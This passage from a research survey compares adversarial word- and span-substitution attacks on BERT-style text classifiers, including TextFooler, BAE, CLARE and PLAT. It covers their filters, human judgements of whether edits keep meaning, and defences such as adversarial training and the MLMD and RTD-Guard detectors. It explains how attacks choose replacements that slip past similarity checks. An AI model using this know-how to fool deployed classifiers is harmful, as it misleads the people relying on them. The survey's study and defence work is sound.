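TextFooler and BAE also require a replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word. This removes some ungrammatical candidates but not opposites such as "good" and "bad", which are both adjectives. The software that assigns parts of speech can also make mistakes. TextFooler changed "biking" to "motorcycle" in one sentence, producing "A man with headphones is motorcycle", apparently because "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb. BAE applies this filter only to replacements, because an insertion has no original word to match.

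A grammar checker catches many of the remaining errors. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran LanguageTool, a free checker with thousands of hand-written rules for English, on 3,115 texts edited by TextFooler or by the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. Errors such as "a grates", with an article before a plural, rose from 20 in the originals to 294, and errors such as "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328. Half of TextFooler's texts contained more errors than their originals.

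A grammar checker accepts odd but grammatical English. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which breaks no grammatical rule. The checker also works poorly on the MR film reviews, because they are all in lower case and have spaces around the punctuation.

Some attacks also limit the perturbation rate. Deng and colleagues let ValCAT change at most 40% of the words in an AG News item and 60% in a sentence pair. Limits this high may have little effect. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested BAE under different limits on TREC's short questions and found the classifiers fairly robust when the attack could change up to 20% of the words. Raising the limit beyond 40% to 50%, which is only three or four words in these questions, helped the attack little. A low limit restricts the attack much more, but a one-word change such as "love" to "hate" can still reverse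 the meaning of the text.

### The probability threshold and CLARE's ablation

CLARE's probability threshold of 0.005 tests only whether a token fits the context, so antonyms of the original word can pass. The threshold can also reject good candidates where many words fit equally well. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 surnames after "Ms", each gets 0.001 and none passes.

Li and colleagues removed CLARE's probability threshold and its similarity filter in turn, on the same 1,000 AG News items:

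| Version of CLARE | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | New grammar errors | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| No similarity filter | 82.4% | 6.9% | 86.8 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| No probability threshold | 95.7% | 6.8% | 162.8 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Removing the similarity filter raised the attack success rate by only 3.3 percentage points and left fluency almost unchanged. Removing the probability threshold raised the success rate to 95.7%, but it nearly doubled perplexity and quadrupled the number of new grammar errors.

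Because trying the whole vocabulary would have taken too long, the version without the threshold drew 200 random tokens for each position and kept those that passed the similarity filter. Its higher success rate therefore means that random words fooled the classifier more often than the masked language model's suggestions did. The model makes the edits readable, but it also excludes many of the words most likely to fool the classifier. Some of the gain may come from having more words to try, because the threshold usually leaves far fewer than 200.

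The version that kept only the similarity filter produced the texts least similar to the originals, with a score of 0.61, compared with 0.70 for the version without that filter. The filter checks a window around each edit, while the final score covers the whole text with all its edits. In this test, the probability threshold did more than the similarity filter to keep the text close to the original.

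### PLAT's comparison between classes

Lei and colleagues consider similarity scores unreliable for preserving the correct label, so PLAT uses a different filter. It asks whether a new phrase is more typical of the original class than of any other. Let *b* be a phrase with tokens *z*₁ … *z*ₘ that PLAT has put into the text *x*. Its likelihood under class *y* is

*L*(*x*, *b*, *y*) = ∏*ₖ* *p*(*z*ₖ | the edited text with *z*ₖ masked, class *y*).

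The filter divides the likelihood under the original class by the highest likelihood under any other class:

*R*(*x*, *b*, *y*) = *L*(*x*, *b*, *y*) / max over *y′* ≠ *y* of *L*(*x*, *b*, *y′*).

PLAT keeps the phrase if *R* is at least 1. The probabilities come from a RoBERTa model that Lei and colleagues trained further on the victim's task, with a label at the start of each text. To get the likelihood under another class, they change the label. Longer phrases have lower likelihoods, but this does not bias the ratio because both likelihoods cover the same tokens.

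Suppose PLAT replaces "awful" in the negative review "The food was awful" (the probabilities are invented):

| New phrase | Likelihood, negative | Likelihood, positive | *R* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not great | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030 | 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004 | 7.5 | keep |
| really great | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 | 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.050 | 0.02 | discard |
| mostly Italian | 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 | 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 | 1 | keep |

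The filter correctly rejects "really great", but it accepts "mostly Italian", which fits both classes equally well and removes the complaint. A threshold above 1 would reject such neutral phrases.

The filter also allows changes in content that do not affect the class. In one successful attack, PLAT turned "Excellent food at this out of the way place" into "I had nothing but fun at this out of the way place". The review is still positive, but the sentence no longer mentions the food.

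Human evaluation would have been costly, so Lei and colleagues tested the filter indirectly. They trained classifiers only on PLAT's edited Yelp reviews, giving each review its original label, and measured accuracy on normal reviews. An edit that changes a review's true label makes it a misleading training example. Accuracy was 88.8% with the filter and 87.3% without it, which suggests that the filter removes some mislabelled texts, though the difference is small. The filter also needs many labelled texts from the victim's task, which an attacker may not have.

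### Thresholds set from human judgements

Researchers usually choose similarity thresholds themselves. Morris and colleagues instead used crowd workers' judgements to set them for TextFooler, in three steps:

1. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. From the answers they chose a minimum word-embedding similarity of 0.9.
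2. With that fixed, they generated texts at minimum sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99. Ten workers rated each text from 1 to 5, where 4 meant that they agreed the meaning was the same. On average, texts at 0.98 reached this level.
3. They added LanguageTool to reject edits that introduced grammar errors.

They put TextFooler's original word threshold at 0.5, although the TextFooler paper gives 0.7. They measure sentence similarity with a version of BERT trained for this purpose, so 0.98 is not on the same scale as a USE score.

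The new constraints raised the average rating from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR, from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp and from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB. The table gives the success rates against BERT classifiers, including runs that dropped one of the new constraints:

| Constraints | MR | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original | 86.6% | 93.2% | 85.0% |
| All three new ones | 10.6% | 5.3% | 13.9% |
| Without the word threshold | 52.9% | 74.6% | 87.1% |
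| Without the sentence threshold | 28.7% | 22.9% | 45.0% |
| Without the grammar checker | 11.6% | 5.8% | 15.0% |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, and the word threshold caused most of the fall. Without it, the attack succeeded on more IMDB reviews than the original TextFooler did, even though every edited text still had to meet the sentence threshold of 0.98. In these runs, the success rate rose with text length, from MR to Yelp to IMDB. This may be because the sentence encoder is less sensitive to one word in a long text, but long texts also offer more words to attack.

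This result matters for attacks that use masked language models because BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE lack the constraint that restricted TextFooler most, which requires each replacement to be close to the original word in an embedding space. BERT-Attack does remove antonyms, but only on sentiment tasks. Morris and colleagues did not test these attacks, so their success rates may not fall by the same amount.

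Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. However, strict thresholds reject some good edits. In ten randomly chosen film reviews, TextFooler succeeded on nine with its original constraints and on one with the stricter ones. One of the blocked attacks had changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which reverses the criticism. Another had changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept. The low success rates therefore probably understate how often a valid adversarial example exists.

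### The same attack in different papers

Published success rates for the same attack on AG News vary widely. Each column below shows results from one set of tests, all against fine-tuned BERT classifiers. The success rates for TextFooler and BERT-Attack from their own papers are calculated from the accuracies before and after the attack.

| Attack | Own paper | CLARE tests | ValCAT tests | PLAT tests |
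|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 86.7% | 56.1% | 52.5% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 88.7% | 63.4% | 49.7% | – |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 79.1% | – | 68.0% |
| ValCAT | 62.6% | – | 62.6% | – |
| PLAT | 95.7% | – | – | 95.7% |

BERT-Attack's success rate varies by 39 percentage points across tests, and TextFooler's by 34. Most of the tests used 1,000 news items, and with a sample that size, random sampling normally shifts a result by about three points in either direction. Several differences between the experiments could explain the rest.

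The similarity threshold probably affects the success rate most. In the BERT-Attack paper, Li and colleagues mention a threshold for discarding dissimilar texts but do not give its value. Their AG News texts had an average similarity of 0.63, so the threshold must have been low. Deng and colleagues required at least 0.8, which is above that average, and BERT-Attack's successful texts averaged 0.873 in their tests. The CLARE tests applied a filter to a 15-word window for every attack, and both BERT-Attack's success rate (63.4%) and its average similarity (0.71) fell between those of the other two papers.

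Preprocessing also matters. The BERT-Attack paper used the same test samples as the TextFooler paper, whose experiments removed punctuation. The CLARE tests kept punctuation, which made the victim model harder to fool. The original AG News items had a perplexity of 62.8 in the CLARE and PLAT tests but 98.4 in the ValCAT tests, so either the texts or the scoring method must have differed.

Text length probably explains little on AG News, because the CLARE tests excluded only texts of more than 100 tokens and the average news item has 43 to 46 words. The limit would matter more on Yelp or IMDB, where many reviews are longer.

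Each team also trained its own victim classifier. On AG News, the classifiers' accuracies were all between 94.2% and 95.0%, but equally accurate models can differ in how easily an attack fools them. On Yelp, the victim's accuracy was 91.8% in the PLAT tests and 95.9% in the CLARE tests. CLARE succeeded on 97.3% of the reviews in the PLAT tests and 79.7% in the CLARE tests.

The papers may also calculate the rate differently. Deng and colleagues count only texts that the victim model originally classified correctly. The CLARE paper does not specify in its definition whether it does the same. If it counted all 1,000 items, its 79.1% would be about 83% by Deng and colleagues' method.

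The gap between CLARE's two results is harder to explain. Lei and colleagues ran CLARE's published code, and their team included one of CLARE's authors. Yet CLARE's success rate on AG News was 11 points lower than in its own paper, while TextFooler's was 9 points higher, so CLARE's lead shrank from 23 points to 2.5. A victim that was harder to fool, or a stricter filter on every attack, would have lowered both rates, but TextFooler's rose.

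In direct comparisons, CLARE beat BERT-Attack by 15.7 points and ValCAT beat it by 12.9, although the figures in the attacks' own papers would rank BERT-Attack above both. Results from direct comparisons can also conflict. BERT-Attack did better than TextFooler in the CLARE tests but worse in the ValCAT tests.

A comparison of search methods shows how misleading different constraints can be. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues had done much worse than TextFooler on IMDB, which suggests that TextFooler's greedy search is better. Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on MR under identical constraints:

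| Constraints | Greedy search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Set from human judgements | 10.6% | 12.0% |

The genetic search succeeded slightly more often in both cases, although it needed over 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from looser constraints. Changing the search method moved the success rate by at most four percentage points, while changing the constraints moved it by more than 80.

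## Whether people read the edited text the same way

BERT-Attack, BAE, CLARE, ValCAT and PLAT all had people read samples of the edited texts. Readers usually still chose the original label for reviews and news items, but less often for pairs of sentences. Two other papers looked at single replacements and found that few keep the meaning. These findings are compatible, because a text can keep its topic or sentiment while its meaning changes.

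### How often readers chose the original label

In four of the studies, readers sorted the texts into classes themselves. The table gives the share of texts or answers that matched the dataset's label:

| Attack | Texts | Readers per text | Originals | Edited texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 100 from IMDB | 3 | 91% | 85% |
| BERT-Attack | 100 from MNLI | 3 | 90% | 70% |
| BAE-R | 100 from each of three sentiment datasets | 3 | 90.3–95.7% | 84.3–85.2% |
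| CLARE | 300 from AG News | 5 | 71% | 68.0% |
| ValCAT | 100 from AG News | 5 | 65% | 63% |

The losses on news and reviews are small, but the loss on MNLI is much larger. Li and colleagues attribute this to how MNLI's creators wrote the sentence pairs. The two sentences share many words, and changing a shared word makes it hard for a reader to give the expected answer. If so, the edit obscured or changed the relation that the classifier was supposed to detect.

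If the fall in readers' accuracy reflects the share of successful attacks that changed the true label, a rough correction would lower BERT-Attack's success rate from 87.5% to about 82% on IMDB and from 86% to about 67% on MNLI's first sentences.

On AG News, readers disagreed with the dataset's labels for about three in ten original items, which makes a small drop in agreement after editing hard to detect. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to overlapping categories, such as business and technology. In their study, readers agreed with the labels for 70.1% of TextFooler's texts, slightly more than for CLARE's, even though TextFooler's English was much worse. Readers can evidently recognise the topic of a news item even when the text is badly damaged.

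The samples are also too small to settle most of these comparisons. With 100 texts in each group and rates this high, chance alone can produce a gap of about nine percentage points, so the fall from 91% to 85% on IMDB may not be real. The 20-point fall on MNLI is too large to be explained by chance. ValCAT's lead over BERT-Attack in the same study, 63% against 62%, amounts to one news item. CLARE's study is the largest, with a margin of error of 2.4 points. That is about the margin for 1,500 independent answers, but each text had five answers, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

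### Asking only about the edited words

In their study of PLAT, Lei and colleagues took 100 successful attacks on Yelp reviews and collected six answers about each text from 60 volunteers. The volunteers saw the original review and its sentiment, with the changes in bold, and said whether any change reversed the sentiment of the part it modified. By this measure, PLAT preserved the label in 77.1% of answers, MAYA in 53.5% and CLARE in 49.8%.

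CLARE's 49.8% is far below the 84% to 85% that BAE-R achieved on sentiment. One reason is that BAE removes antonyms on sentiment tasks and CLARE doesn't. The question put to the volunteers probably matters too, because their answers count reversed phrases, including some in reviews that would have kept their original label. When CLARE changed "plummeted" to "soared" in the complaint about food, it reversed the sentiment of that sentence. But the review goes on to call the clam chowder "watery and gross", and most readers would still call the whole review negative. CLARE also changed "I love this place" to "I hate this place" in a review whose next sentence begins "I love everything there".

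The same volunteers were much stricter about meaning, judging that PLAT's changes preserved it in 39.8% of answers and CLARE's in 33.3%. For example, PLAT changed "Excellent food" to "I had nothing but fun", which is still positive but no longer mentions the food.

The papers' own examples include several other failures:

| Attack | Original | Edited | Victim's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | that did not impact our service | that did not enhance our service | positive → negative |
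| MAYA | Portions very large and fresh | Portions very large and expensive | positive → negative |
| CLARE | have to do something sooner or later | have to do nothing sooner or later | entailment → neutral |
| CLARE | These routes typically follow mountain ranges | These routes cannot follow continental ranges | entailment → not entailment |

In the last two cases, the edits gave good reason for the victim classifier's answer to change. In the third, a speaker describes a car that needs attention, and the second sentence of the pair says the speaker might have to work on it. That no longer follows once "something" becomes "nothing". In the fourth, the classifier must decide whether a sentence answers a question about what migrating birds usually follow, and the edited sentence lists what their routes cannot follow. Both still count as successful attacks in an experiment.

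### How natural and how similar the texts seemed

Readers found texts edited with masked language models more natural than TextFooler's. Garg and Ramakrishnan showed their annotators 50 ordinary texts, then asked them to rate others from 1 (certainly adversarial) to 5 (certainly original). On two of the datasets, BAE-R's texts averaged 3.91 and 3.89, TextFooler's averaged 3.17 and 3.41, and the originals averaged 4.26 and 4.35.

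BAE-R+I, which inserts a word after each replacement, scored lower than BAE-R on naturalness and sentiment, although its texts had higher USE similarity to the originals. Garg and Ramakrishnan take this as evidence that the similarity score is a poor substitute for human judgement.

Li and colleagues showed judges original news items alongside their CLARE and TextFooler versions, using only items on which both attacks had succeeded. On closeness of meaning, 56.1% of answers favoured CLARE and 15.8% favoured TextFooler. On fluency and grammar, the figures were 42.5% and 8.9%, with nearly half of the answers neutral. However, judges had instructions to ignore differences in names and numbers when comparing meanings. CLARE's change from "LOS ANGELES" to "Milwaukee NEXT" would therefore have counted for little, even though CLARE often edits nouns and names when attacking news. A preference for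 CLARE also shows only that judges found its version closer to the original than TextFooler's, not that it kept the meaning.

Deng and colleagues had five annotators, all with a certificate from a Chinese university English test, compare ValCAT with BERT-Attack on 100 news items. Both attacks had made the victim classifier predict the same wrong class for each item. On a scale from 1 to 5, ValCAT averaged 3.37 for fluency and grammar, BERT-Attack 2.98 and the originals 3.97, so ValCAT closed about 40% of the gap between BERT-Attack and the originals. For similarity to the original, ValCAT averaged 3.92 and BERT-Attack 3.41.

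### How many candidates are synonyms

The papers that introduced these attacks evaluated finished texts. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, instead examined the lists of candidate replacements. They took AG News items that TextFooler had successfully attacked and, for each word it had changed, collected 30 candidates from each of three sources. They sorted the candidates with WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word.

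The separation by sense matters because a synonym for the wrong sense of a word can fit the sentence badly. PWWS, an attack that takes its candidates from WordNet, changed "blood" to "lineage" in a news item about a scientist who analysed a politician's blood. Chiang and Lee found that only 20.2% of PWWS's replacements were synonyms in the right sense and 75.4% were synonyms in another sense.

The table shows the average make-up of a list of 30 candidates from the other sources:

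| Source | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the same word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embedding | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

An average of 0.08 means at most 8% of the lists contained any synonym in the right sense. Leaving the word visible raised the average to 0.14 but also slightly raised the number of antonyms. This suggests that BERT proposes more related words of all kinds, including opposites, when the word is visible.

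Chiang and Lee attribute the masked mode to BERT-Attack and the visible mode to BAE, but according to the attacks' own papers, BAE masks the word and BERT-Attack leaves it in place. The mix-up does not affect the measurements, but 0.08 is the figure for BAE's method and 0.14 is the figure for BERT-Attack's.

WordNet is a strict standard for judging replacements. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, BERT's top 50 suggestions for a masked word included a substitute proposed by human annotators about 80% of the time. Their lists were longer and their words came from a different benchmark, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 80% and 8%. People evidently accept many substitutes that WordNet does not list under the right sense. Chiang and Lee consider the words in the last column mostly unrelated to the originals, but they acknowledge that no human evaluators rated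 these words. Their figures therefore show that BERT rarely proposes dictionary synonyms, but not how many of its other candidates would be acceptable.

They also tested whether the usual filters catch bad candidates. Word-embedding similarity separated antonyms from right-sense synonyms almost perfectly, scoring 0.980, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But it scored only 0.627 on wrong-sense synonyms. It scored 0.433 on other forms of the same word, because "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. A stricter threshold therefore favours changes such as a wrong verb ending, which keep the meaning but break the grammar.

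Sentence similarity did worse, since replacing words with antonyms lowered the USE score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Replacing up to ten words with random common ones still left the score at roughly 0.80 or above, while many attacks set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. A grammar checker did not compensate for this. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 error-free news items, LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors.

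### Ratings of single replacements

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the replacements themselves. They showed 100 replacements from each of four attacks, each in an 11-word window of its text with the changed word highlighted. Ten crowd workers rated whether the change preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". The ratings were low, and they were similarly low for another 100 word pairs per attack shown without context.

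Hauser and colleagues call a replacement valid if its average rating reaches a chosen threshold, and an attack valid only if all its replacements are. Let *q* be the share of valid replacements and *p*(*i*) the share of successful attacks that change *i* words. If the replacements in a text are independent, the share of valid attacks is

Σ*ᵢ* *p*(*i*) × *q*^*i*.

With TextFooler's *q* of 0.24, an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time, one that changes two words 5.8%, and one that changes three words 1.4%. The estimates for a threshold of 5 are:

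| Attack | Average rating in context | Replacements rated above 5 | Estimated valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

This is the source of the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning. The paper extrapolated that figure from ratings of single words rather than complete texts, and the figure depends on the assumption of independence.

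Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimates are, if anything, too high. Readers probably become less willing to accept a text as the number of changes grows, and the last replacement in a successful attack is often milder than the others. But valid replacements may cluster in the same texts, which would make the estimates too low. If a quarter of the texts contained only valid replacements and the rest contained none, a quarter of the attacks would be valid, but the formula would give 6% for texts with two changes. If every text had the same number of changes, only about 7% of BERT-Attack's texts and 3% of BAE's would be valid even with complete clustering.

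BAE received the lowest ratings even though its sentence filter was the strictest in the comparison, with a minimum USE similarity of 0.936, compared with 0.2 for BERT-Attack. A high similarity score did not ensure that BAE's replacements meant the same as the original words.

The way researchers ask the question also affects the answer. In the BERT-Attack paper, judges gave edited IMDB reviews an average semantic score of 3.9, compared with 4.1 for the originals. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people comparing two long documents overlook details and agree too readily that the documents are similar, so the researchers highlighted the change in their own study. In a trial run, many workers misunderstood the task and agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then added a warning and an example, and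 rejected workers who failed similar test pairs.

### When the label survives a change of meaning

An attack on a classifier does not strictly need synonyms, because the edited text only has to keep its correct label, and texts with very different content can share a label such as "sport". PLAT changed "Giddy Phelps Touches Gold for First Time" to "Swimmers: Phelps Touches Gold for First Time", and the victim classifier labelled the item as world news. "Swimmers" is not a synonym of "giddy", but a story about Michael Phelps winning a medal is still about sport, so the classifier was wrong.

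For news topics, this reply answers most of the criticism. Label agreement fell by only two or three percentage points after edits by CLARE and ValCAT, even though those edits often change facts. Most of the edits therefore work as tests of a topic classifier, though they would fail as paraphrases.

Attacks on sentiment classifiers usually target the word that expresses the opinion. Readers still chose the original label for about 85% of the texts edited by BERT-Attack and BAE-R, so most of those attacks did fool the classifier. But Hauser and colleagues compared how often words occur in each class of the training data, and found that many replacements add evidence for the opposite sentiment. On Yelp, 75.3% of the words that BERT-Attack removed were relatively more common in reviews with the correct label, compared with only 35.6% of the words it inserted. It is not unreasonable for a classifier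 to respond to this evidence. Human readers can still judge a long review by its unchanged sentences, which a one-sentence review lacks.

The reply hardly applies to inference, where the label depends on exactly what each sentence states. Changing "something" to "nothing" can change the correct label, and readers' agreement on MNLI fell by 20 points. Fact-checking has the same problem. Human judges in 2025 found that few of BeamAttack's edited fact-checking texts had kept their meaning. On such tasks, a success rate is weak evidence of how often the classifier was wrong unless people have checked the labels.

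### Whether span edits do better

In their own studies, ValCAT and PLAT both scored better with readers than the word-level attacks. PLAT's 27-point lead over CLARE in preserving sentiment is too large to be due to chance in a 100-text sample, but its 6.5-point lead in preserving meaning could be. The two attacks were about level in fluency. Readers preferred PLAT in 33.1% of answers and CLARE in 34.6%, and rated them equal in 32.3%.

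Longer edits are probably not the main reason for PLAT's lead. MAYA also rewrites phrases, but preserved the sentiment in only 53.5% of answers, close to CLARE's 49.8%. Unlike MAYA, PLAT fills blanks with BART and rejects phrases more typical of another class. That filter targets what the volunteers were asked about, so it may account for much of the lead. ValCAT's higher ratings could likewise come from T5 rather than from replacing longer spans. The version that replaces only single words, each with up to three new ones, achieved nearly all of the improvement in perplexity.

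The two linguists who compared TREPAT's texts with those of its competitors in 2025 also tended to prefer its span edits for preserving meaning. But TREPAT's language model was given the original words, which are hidden from T5 and BART. None of these studies had readers compare one-word and longer replacements from the same model under the same filters, so they don't show whether the preference is due to replacing longer spans.

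### A defence against similar words

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than its critics suggest, and they support this with a defence in two steps:

1. During training, find the 40% of words in each text that matter most to the classifier, leaving out stop words. Replace them with random neighbours from the counter-fitted embedding, favouring the less similar ones as attacks do. Train on the original and altered texts together.
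2. To classify a new text, make eight copies and replace 40% of the words in each with random neighbours, again leaving out stop words. Add up the classifier's outputs for the eight copies and choose the class with the highest total.

The second step works because an attack depends on a few carefully chosen words, and random replacement is likely to remove some of them. The table gives attack success rates when every replacement must have an embedding similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word:

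| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Step 1 only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 85.0% | 52.4% | 3.9% |
| | BERT-Attack | 20.7% | 18.6% | 3.7% |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 90.5% | 29.8% | 4.4% |
| | BERT-Attack | 49.5% | 16.5% | 4.9% |

The defence reduced accuracy on ordinary texts by less than one percentage point. Training on AG News took five and a half hours, compared with 160 hours for a method that generates real adversarial examples during training.

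For BERT-Attack, much of the reduction came from the similarity limit rather than the defence. Without the limit, its success rate was 79.4% on AG News and 93.5% on Yelp. BAE's success rate on AG News fell from 14.3% to 0.3% before any defence was applied, because almost none of BERT's suggestions passed both the similarity limit and BAE's own sentence filter. TextFooler already had the similarity limit for words, but it compared each new version of the text with the previous one. When Hauser and colleagues changed it to compare every version with the original text, its success rate fell to about 25% on AG News and 49% on Yelp, also without any defence.

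The figures below 5% do not apply to BERT-Attack as published, since it can use words outside the limit. The researchers also ran the attacks against the classifier without the second step, which they applied only to the finished texts. A real attacker would query the whole system and could keep searching for words that survive the random replacements. Hauser and colleagues expect this would still be difficult, because the random changes make the system's answers a less reliable guide to which words to replace, but they did not test it.

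## Defences against word and span substitution

The simplest defence is to train the classifier on texts altered by an attack. This helps against that attack, but less reliably against others. Other defences detect replaced words in incoming texts, or prove that limited edits cannot change the classifier's prediction. Most of the evidence concerns attacks that edit single words.

### Adversarial training

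For a training text *x* with label *y*, adversarial training runs an attack *A* on the current classifier and trains on the edited text as well as the original. The combined loss is

*L*(*x*, *y*) + α *L*(*A*(*x*), *y*),

where α sets the weight of the edited text. The edited text keeps the label *y*. If the attack has changed "good" to "bad", the classifier therefore learns to treat a complaint as praise.

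The papers that introduced BERT-Attack, CLARE and ValCAT all report a test of this defence:

| Attack | Dataset | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | MNLI | accuracy under attack | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| CLARE | AG News | success rate | 79.1% | 61.1% |
| ValCAT | Yelp | success rate | 93.1% | 72.4% |

Assuming accuracy on unedited MNLI pairs stayed near 85%, BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 90.7% to about 73%. Each attack's success rate therefore fell by around 20 percentage points, but each still succeeded on most texts.

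The BERT-Attack and CLARE papers tested the retrained classifier against the same attack that supplied the training examples. Yoo and Qi call such an improvement "hardly surprising", and also tested classifiers on attacks not used in training. To speed up adversarial training, they rank words by the classifier's gradients, which takes one pass through the model instead of one query per word, and they use a smaller sentence encoder. Their method took 100 minutes to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, while TextFooler took almost five hours. They train the classifier for one round on ordinary texts and then for three rounds with new adversarial examples, equal in number to 20% of the training set.

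One study tested adversarial training with two attacks, one that takes replacement words from an embedding and one that takes them from BERT. Training with either attack lowered the success rate of both, by up to 70% when the same attack was used for training and testing. A BERT classifier trained with the embedding-based attack correctly labelled over 70% of the IMDB and Yelp texts that had fooled an ordinary BERT classifier.

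Training with the embedding's candidates could improve accuracy on ordinary texts, on texts from other domains, or on both, while training with BERT's candidates tended to reduce both. This is probably because BERT's candidates change the meaning more often, so more of the edited texts carry a wrong label. Training a classifier on the output of masked-model attacks to help it resist them may therefore reduce its accuracy on ordinary texts.

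### A hardened classifier against phrase edits

Lei and colleagues tested whether a defence that doesn't use phrase edits protects against them. They attacked a Yelp classifier trained with TAVAT, which changes a text's token vectors rather than its words. TAVAT shifts the vectors slightly in directions that increase the classifier's loss and trains the classifier to give the right answer anyway.

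| Attack | Success, ordinary classifier | Success, TAVAT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.5% | 64.2% |
| CLARE | 97.3% | 92.5% |
| PLAT | 98.4% | about 99% |

TAVAT gave no protection against PLAT, probably mainly because PLAT chooses words that suit the context, and these can lie much further from the original than the small shifts that TAVAT trains against. TextFooler's replacements resemble those shifts because they are nearest neighbours in an embedding. CLARE also chooses words that suit the context, and its success rate fell by only 4.8 points. Since CLARE fills one mask at a time, the length of PLAT's edits is probably not the main reason that TAVAT failed against it.

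PLAT also has more freedom than the other two attacks because it has no similarity threshold and can choose from thousands of fillings. It could probably get past a moderately stronger classifier. A fairer test would give one-word and longer replacements the same limits.

ValCAT's success rate fell from 93.1% to 72.4% after adversarial training, which suggests that this defence can reduce the success of span attacks too. The drop was slightly larger than CLARE's, but the two tests used different datasets.

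### Masking and refilling the text

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and flags texts that someone appears to have edited. Language models can help with this because they estimate how well each word fits its context. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, present a detector called MLMD, which works as follows:

1. Mask each word of the submitted text in turn.
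2. Fill each mask with RoBERTa's three most probable tokens, which turns a text of *n* words into 3*n* new versions.
3. Run the classifier on every version, and calculate the share that keep the label of the submitted text.
4. Flag the text if this share is below a threshold.

A classifier wrongly labelled BAE's sentence "This movie offers enough delights and surprises" as negative. Refilling each of its seven words in three ways gives 21 versions. If RoBERTa replaces "enough" with "many", the label may return to positive. Refilling other words may also restore the label, because an attack usually stops as soon as the label changes, which tends to leave the text close to the boundary between classes. The score is the share of versions that keep the original label, so if nine versions changed it, the score would be 12/21, or 0.57. Ordinary texts mostly score close to 1.

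MLMD was tested with BERT as the victim model, on test sets that were half adversarial. Against TextFooler, it correctly classified 98.3% of texts as adversarial or clean on AG News and 94.6% on IMDB. Against PWWS, which uses WordNet synonyms, the figures were 95.9% and 94.3%. The other two attacks tested, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, mainly misspell words. The paper includes no attack that uses a masked language model or replaces spans.

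A replaced span could be harder for MLMD to undo than a single word. If an attack has changed "like molten metal" to "nothing like air", masking "air" leaves "nothing like" in place, and RoBERTa will predict a word that fits it. The method also takes a lot of computation for long texts, since a 215-word review requires 645 extra predictions.

### Looking for replaced tokens

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use a language model whose training task was to find replaced words. The model, ELECTRA, learned from texts in which a masked language model had replaced about 15% of the tokens. For each token, it had to decide whether it was the original. RTD-Guard uses ELECTRA without further training:

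1. Have ELECTRA estimate the probability that each token is a replacement.
2. Mask the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. Run the classifier on the submitted text and on the masked text.
4. Flag the text if the probability of the predicted class moves by more than 0.3.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a story about an email scam, and the classifier changed its label from technology to world news. RTD-Guard masked most of the new words, and the probability of "technology" returned to 0.96.

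Zhu and colleagues tested four attacks: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE, and a stricter version of TextFooler by Morris and colleagues. The table gives the share of adversarial texts that each of three detectors caught while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary texts. The perplexity detector flags texts to which GPT-2 assigns low probability. The word-frequency detector replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

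| Detector | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: BAE | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: BAE | Yelp: TextFooler | Yelp: BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 69.5% | 23.0% | 43.9% | 23.7% | 39.8% | 17.8% |
| Word frequency | 82.4% | 65.0% | 84.6% | 62.1% | 84.7% | 62.4% |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

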